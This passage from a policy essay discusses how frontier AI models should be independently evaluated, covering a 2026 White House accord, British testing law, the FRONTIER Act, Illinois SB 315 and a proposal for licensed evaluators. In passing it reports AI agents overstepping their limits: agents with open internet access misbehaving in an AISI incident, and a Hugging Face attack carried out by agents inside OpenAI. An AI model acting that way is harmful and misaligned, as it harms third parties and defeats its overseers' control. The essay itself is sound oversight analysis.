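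Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The companies' promises cover internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, so a company could choose a lenient auditor or drop the commitment without a legal penalty.

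Kalkar and colleagues worry that the Accord endorses a system in which companies choose and pay their own evaluators. The Accord may have had some effect, because it gave OpenAI a public commitment to cite when it launched its embedded programme in November. But any such effect is hard to separate from the effect of public pressure after the Hugging Face attack.

### The debate in Britain

Britain has no law that requires pre-deployment testing, and AISI depends on voluntary agreements. AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in July that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. The government's AI update of 7 September listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

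eWeek points out that a testing law would have to specify whether it covers only the base model or also an agent with tools, login credentials and internet access. In AISI's own July incident, the agents that misbehaved had open internet access and no developers' cyber filters. A law limited to the base model could miss what agents do with such access, but covering every agent built on the model could require far more tests than AISI could run.

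Developers now give AISI early access partly because it isn't a regulator and can't block their launches. If its results could delay a release, developers might share only what the law required. A legal right of access would protect AISI if a developer stopped cooperating, but it might make informal help from the developer's staff harder to get.

### Who should appoint, pay and license the evaluators?

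In November 2026 Kalkar and colleagues set out how an IVO system could work. All four belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation and so have an interest in the growth of the field, but their plan deals with practical questions that most of the laws leave open:

| Question | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act | Kalkar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator? | The developer | The developer, from licensed IVOs | An independent fund administrator |
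| Who pays? | The developer | Not settled for IVOs in the main text | Companies, through a compulsory fee |
| Who licenses it? | Nobody | The Department of Commerce | A separate oversight body |
| Who is liable for a bad assessment? | The Act doesn't say | The IVO, but only for wilful misconduct | The IVO pays to redo deficient work and can lose its status |

Their main argument for taking the choice away from developers comes from the 2008 financial crisis. Before the crisis, a bank that didn't get the top rating for its securities from one rating agency could go to another, even though the agencies were licensed. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could likewise look for the most lenient licensed IVO, although an IVO risks losing its licence if the models it approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards.

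Koivula and Tlaie's voluntary assessment fund lacks a binding levy, which a compulsory fee would supply. The model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees US auditors and collects fees that public companies must pay by law. Kalkar and colleagues contrast this with Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, but the board still depends on Meta for more money.

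They also borrow from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, and would bar IVOs from selling advice to companies they evaluate. Accenture's consulting work with Anthropic would be hard to reconcile with that rule.

The licensing body could be public or private, but it shouldn't do evaluations itself. Kalkar and colleagues suggest protecting it from political shifts and government salary caps, which seems wise after what happened at CAISI. Licences would cover particular kinds of work, so an IVO licensed to assess classroom tutors wouldn't automatically be allowed to test a model's hacking skills. The body would inspect a sample of each IVO's work and could withdraw its licence.

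If a developer refused to share information, an arbitration authority would settle the dispute. The IVO could also publish a finding that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. This would make it harder for a developer to benefit from withholding records, because customers would see an inconclusive finding instead of a reassuring one.

Liability is the least developed part of the plan. Kalkar and colleagues want legal consequences for IVOs that leak secrets, but they say little about an IVO that carelessly approves a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act would make licensed IVOs immune from claims over catastrophes, except for deaths or serious injuries that someone can prove they caused by wilful misconduct. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously injured. No small nonprofit could pay such claims, and perhaps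 few would take the work without protection. But immunity for ordinary carelessness gives IVOs less reason to be careful, so the system would depend heavily on Commerce revoking licences.

Kalkar and colleagues want IVOs to evaluate AI in the setting where it is used, because the same model may be low-risk for drafting emails and high-risk for screening job applicants. They criticise the current laws for focusing on catastrophic risks and frontier companies. Their approach suits a hospital or employer choosing a product, but it would have helped less against the Hugging Face attack, which came from agents inside OpenAI and not from a customer's use of a product. Both kinds of evaluation are needed, and one licence or method is unlikely to suit both.

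### The case against mandates

Compulsory evaluation could become a paperwork exercise. Kalkar and colleagues, who favour independent verification organisations (IVOs), warn that a lucrative market could reduce evaluation to checklists. Illinois's law is vulnerable to this because it has companies evaluated against their own frameworks. A company that makes two vague promises can pass more easily than a careful rival that makes ten precise ones. The law allows penalties for misleading statements, but a vague promise isn't necessarily misleading.

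The shortage of evaluators is a second problem. If five developers qualified as very large under the FRONTIER Act and each needed a team of 18, three times the size of METR's team at Anthropic, they would need 90 people in total. That doesn't sound impossible for so important a task, but strict independence rules would shrink the pool, because many people with the right skills have worked for the developers or share their social circles. Kalkar and colleagues also note that there is no established system yet for certifying AI evaluators.

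Lawmakers have dealt with the shortage in different ways. The EU's code excuses a developer that can't find a qualified evaluator. Under the FRONTIER Act, the deadline for IVO assessments starts to run only after Commerce has licensed an IVO that can take on a client. Illinois makes no such exception. Its auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have demonstrated competence, which includes experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. A large consultancy that hires such experts could qualify by 2028, but these conditions may favour firms that know how to audit paperwork over model testers.

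The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that companies also object to the burden of the "aggressive auditing regime" in the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. The cost of an audit is a weak objection for a developer that has spent $10 billion on AI. The risk of leaks is a more serious one, because each new set of auditors and officials gives thieves another target. However, both American texts allow security measures such as reading documents on site.

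Rules can also become outdated. The FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Department raise the computing and revenue thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let a company train a dangerous model with less than 10^26 operations, Congress would have to change the law to cover it.

The strongest objection seems to be that we don't yet know which tests to require. A law that fixed a list of tests in 2024 would now make evaluators spend time on tasks that the best models solve easily. But this objection applies much less to giving evaluators a right of access, protecting their pay and setting a deadline for publication, because none of these requires lawmakers to choose a test, and each would still be useful after the tests changed.
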